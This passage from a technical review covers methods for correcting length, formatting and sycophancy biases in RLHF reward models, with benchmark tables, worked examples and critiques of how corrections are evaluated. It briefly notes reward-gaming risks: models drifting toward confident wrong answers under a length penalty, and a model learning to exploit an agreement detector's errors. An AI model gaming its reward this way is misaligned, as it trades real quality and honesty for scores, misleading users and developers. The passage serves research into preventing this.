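Some newer corrections act inside the reward model or on individual training pairs. Shinoda and colleagues look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores an answer, they set these neurons, which make up less than 2% of the total, to their median activity. They describe this as asking what the reward would be if the answers were equal on these features.

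In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweight the training pairs rather than modify the network directly. They estimate how much extra weight on each pair would raise or lower the model's loss on chosen sets of test questions, calculate pair weights that should move those losses in the desired direction, and retrain.

Both groups used RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model rewrites correct and incorrect answers in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting). The correct answer has the richer style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the richer style in Hard pairs. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first three rows are for one reward model and the last two are for another.

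| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
| Subtracting a length curve (Huang and colleagues' method) | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 |
| Editing neurons | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Reweighting, three targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Reweighting, fifteen targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |

Most of the gains on Hard pairs come with losses on Easy ones. This is expected, because lowering the bonus for a cue helps when the cue points to the wrong answer and hurts when it points to the right one. Subtracting the length curve overcorrected. The model then did better on Hard pairs (80%) than on Easy ones (60%), so it was now rewarding the plainer style. Accuracy on Normal pairs, where only content differs, hardly changed under any correction.

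Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their method avoids this trade-off, but the method changed very little in this reward model. In a second, smaller reward model, it raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 1.9 points and lowered it on Easy pairs by 0.5. But training a language model with the edited rewards usually improved its win rate.

Reweighting is more promising for screening in principle, because it can give different weights to votes for the same cue. In the formatting example, the correct weights for wins by a formatted answer are 11%, 33% and 47% at quality gaps of −2, 0 and 2, whereas balancing keeps a third of the wins at every gap. But Wang and colleagues chose their weights to make the model worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones, and that target doesn't distinguish votes that came from screening from other votes. The method makes side effects easier to trace. When accuracy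 fell on some safety questions, they found a small group of training pairs that was largely responsible and confirmed this by removing it.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that reward models trained with a causal regularizer did better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. But a regularizer that makes the reward independent of length would remove the effect of length whether it came from raters' screening or from a real preference, so it doesn't distinguish the two either.

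### Keeping length from overruling quality

A developer can also control length during reinforcement learning without changing the reward model. Many algorithms now sample a group of answers to each prompt, then reinforce those with an above-average reward and discourage the rest. Adding a brevity bonus to the rewards can change which answers are above average.

For example, suppose four answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The last two are short and get a bonus of 0.4 each, which raises the mean to 0.7. The second answer's reward hasn't changed, but it is now below average, so training discourages that answer and reinforces the third instead.

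Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found that one such method reversed the direction of reinforcement for 11.7% of answers when rewards were graded, compared with 0.3% when they converted the same rewards to pass or fail. Their alternative, QGLAS, uses only the original rewards to determine what to reinforce. Among answers with above-average rewards, it then strengthens reinforcement only for those shorter than the group's average length, and does so more when the group's rewards are similar.

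In tests on two language models, QGLAS produced outputs about 32% shorter than those from training without length control. It kept 98% to 102% of the quality gain from that training, averaged over three benchmarks, while two earlier methods kept 68% to 76% at similar lengths.

However, QGLAS measures quality by the reward model's score. If screening has led the reward model to score a formatted answer of true quality 0 above a plain answer of true quality 1, QGLAS guarantees that training keeps following that mistaken ranking. It prevents a length bonus from doing further damage, but doesn't correct the reward.

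### Removing one bias can strengthen another

In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a length penalty worked as intended, but the model still got worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and four random seeds per setting.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
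| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline.

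Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: when the developer removes one bias, training shifts to a related one. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, while reward models already favour confident answers. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, and shorter answers might have hurt accuracy directly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than of how it did so.

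Other linked pairs of features could cause the same problem. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Answers that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore also favour agreement.

Raters may screen for several cues at once. If headings and length both make an answer look careful, removing the reward for headings leaves the reward for length, and a language model can learn to pass the same screen by writing more.

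### Why a fixed test set can't certify a correction

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or replaces the bias with another. This holds even if the tester knows the true value of every answer in the set.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are three kinds of answer, and the original reward overrates length by 1 and confidence by 1.5.

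| Answer | True value | Original reward | Reward after removing the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Short and careful | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Short, confident and wrong | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under strong optimization, the original reward leads to the long answer. If the starting model writes only careful answers, the correction moves it to the short careful one and raises the true value from 1.0 to 1.2. If the starting model sometimes writes confident wrong answers, the correction moves it to those and the value falls to 0. A test on a fixed set of all three answers gives the same result in both cases, because it doesn't depend on what the starting model writes. (The actual proof uses a continuous version with four starting models.)

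A developer can check a correction by optimizing against the reward before and after it, then comparing the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough to classify the outcome if the developer measures the true value and all the other unwanted features. This is nearly true by definition, since they define the outcomes by those measurements. In practice, they recommend using best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run on at least two unrelated starting models and recording length, confidence and sycophancy.

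This takes more computation than a fixed test, and it can rule out substitution only among the features the developer measures. It also needs a measure of true value, which votes from raters who screen would not provide, so the judges would have to read the answers in full.

In a survey of 30 published works on correcting preference biases, Lamparth and colleagues found none with enough evidence to certify success. Five had at least one setting in which the true reward fell, although two of those failures appeared only in the survey's own tests. Another twelve reported improvements after optimization but did not measure enough other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in true reward after optimization. Most of these corrections may still be useful, since missing evidence of success does not show that they failed.

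The new tests included the length calibration by Huang and colleagues. Across five reward models, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled. But developers choose between answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the calibration made the four newest reward models penalize length on a general benchmark. For three of them, the new negative correlation was stronger than the original positive one. A method by Fein and colleagues that removes a feature's direction inside the reward model still improved results for four of the five reward models.

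### Stopping the cue from spreading

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction with a narrower aim. It lets the reward model keep its mistakes but prevents training from making a behaviour more common than it was in the starting model. Of all the trained models that satisfy this condition, they pick the one closest, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to what ordinary training would produce. They prove that the developer can get this model by subtracting a penalty from every answer with the behaviour:

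penalty = max{0, τ · log(m₁/m₀)}.

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/τ) among the starting model's answers with and without the behaviour. When formatting has a bonus of 1.10 and is unrelated to the rest of the reward, m₁/m₀ is e^(1.10/τ), so the penalty is 1.10 at any τ. The developer can set the penalty without knowing the screening rate, or even that raters screened. If training would make formatting rarer anyway, the penalty is zero.

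The penalty doesn't correct the other scores. In the three-answer example at τ = 0.5, a penalty of 0.31 keeps the formatted answer at a third of the outputs and raises the good plain answer from 49% to 63%, but training on true quality would raise it to 96%. The constraint can also be harmful when a behaviour should become more common, for instance if users want more formatting than the starting model provides.

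Shapira and colleagues designed the penalty to reduce sycophancy, and they apply it only where the user has a false belief. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a language model could learn to exploit the detector's errors. Formatting is much easier to detect than agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalty is minimal but do not test it. They do cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

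### Training raters and rewording the question

Developers can also try to make raters' choices fit the preference model better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, where people compared routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid. In one preference model, people favour the route that has earned more points so far, while in the other they favour the route with the better decisions, even if those haven't led to more points yet. The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules, then tried to move people towards one model or the other.

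| Change to the task | People per group | Towards points earned | Towards better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number for each route | 39–43 | closer fit (p < 0.01) | closer fit (p < 0.01) |
| Train people to use the model | 10 | closer fit (p < 0.01) | closer fit (p < 0.01) |
| Train on one task, then rate another | 10 | closer fit (p < 0.01) | no clear effect |
| Change only the question | 9 | small effect (p < 0.05) | small, not significant |

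Showing raters the numbers isn't practical for real ratings, because it requires knowing the true reward in advance. Training can work without that knowledge, but it takes effort. The researchers suspect that learning to judge decisions and then learning a new task tired people out. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" takes almost no extra effort. In a follow-up, however, a question intended to move people towards a third model significantly moved them towards the better-decisions model instead.

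Closer agreement with the model also didn't guarantee a better reward. People trained to judge by points earned followed the model closely, but rewards learned from their choices produced good routes less often than rewards learned from untrained people's choices.

A developer could train raters of AI answers to meet the assumption that they compare both answers in full, by having them practise on pairs where the better answer looks worse and giving feedback after each vote. The grid experiments make it plausible that this would help, but they used small groups and a task with no long texts to skip. Training could also teach raters to distrust formatting they would otherwise find useful.

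### Equalizing cues, splitting the question and filtering raters

The case for three further changes rests on the screening model rather than on experiments with raters.

A developer could give both answers the same formatting and similar lengths before anyone rates them, much as RM-Bench does with its Normal pairs. Screening on those cues would then decide no votes, so quality would have its full effect on them. But rewriting may introduce errors, and shortening a thorough answer to match a thin one removes part of what made it better. Raters could also start to screen on something else, such as the opening sentence. And because the votes would contain no information about formatting, the reward model might keep any formatting bias it started with, like the slight preference for bold text that Zhang and colleagues found in a model trained without any.

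Asking raters two questions would keep that information. They could first mark any answer they would dismiss at a glance, then read both and say which has the better content. The developer would train on the content judgments and use the marks to study screening. If this doubled the time per comparison, a budget for 1,000 votes would buy 500. For equally good answers, the standard error of the log-odds would then be about 0.09, compared with a screening error of 1.10 at λ = 0.5 and 0.20 at λ = 0.1. The loss of data is therefore worth accepting if the second question makes raters read both answers. The developer would need to check this, because a rater who has just dismissed an answer may simply repeat that verdict.

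Filtering out inconsistent raters could make the problem worse. Suppose half the raters always screen on formatting and half always read both answers. Each rater sees the same pair twice, and the two answers are equally good but only one is formatted. A screener votes the same way both times, while a careful rater does so half the time. If a consistency filter removes a third of the careful raters and no screeners, the share of screeners rises from 50% to 60% and the cue bonus rises from 1.10 to 1.39.

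A better filter would use pairs in which experts agree that the formatted answer is much worse. If it is worse by 4, careful raters pick it about 2% of the time. Removing anyone who picks the formatted answer in at least two of five such pairs would exclude every constant screener and almost no careful raters. It would also exclude people who read everything and strongly prefer formatting, so a developer who cares about that preference would have to measure it separately.

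The filter fails if every rater screens some of the time. If everyone screened half the time, the same rule would remove 82% of the raters, and the 18% who passed would screen just as often as those removed.
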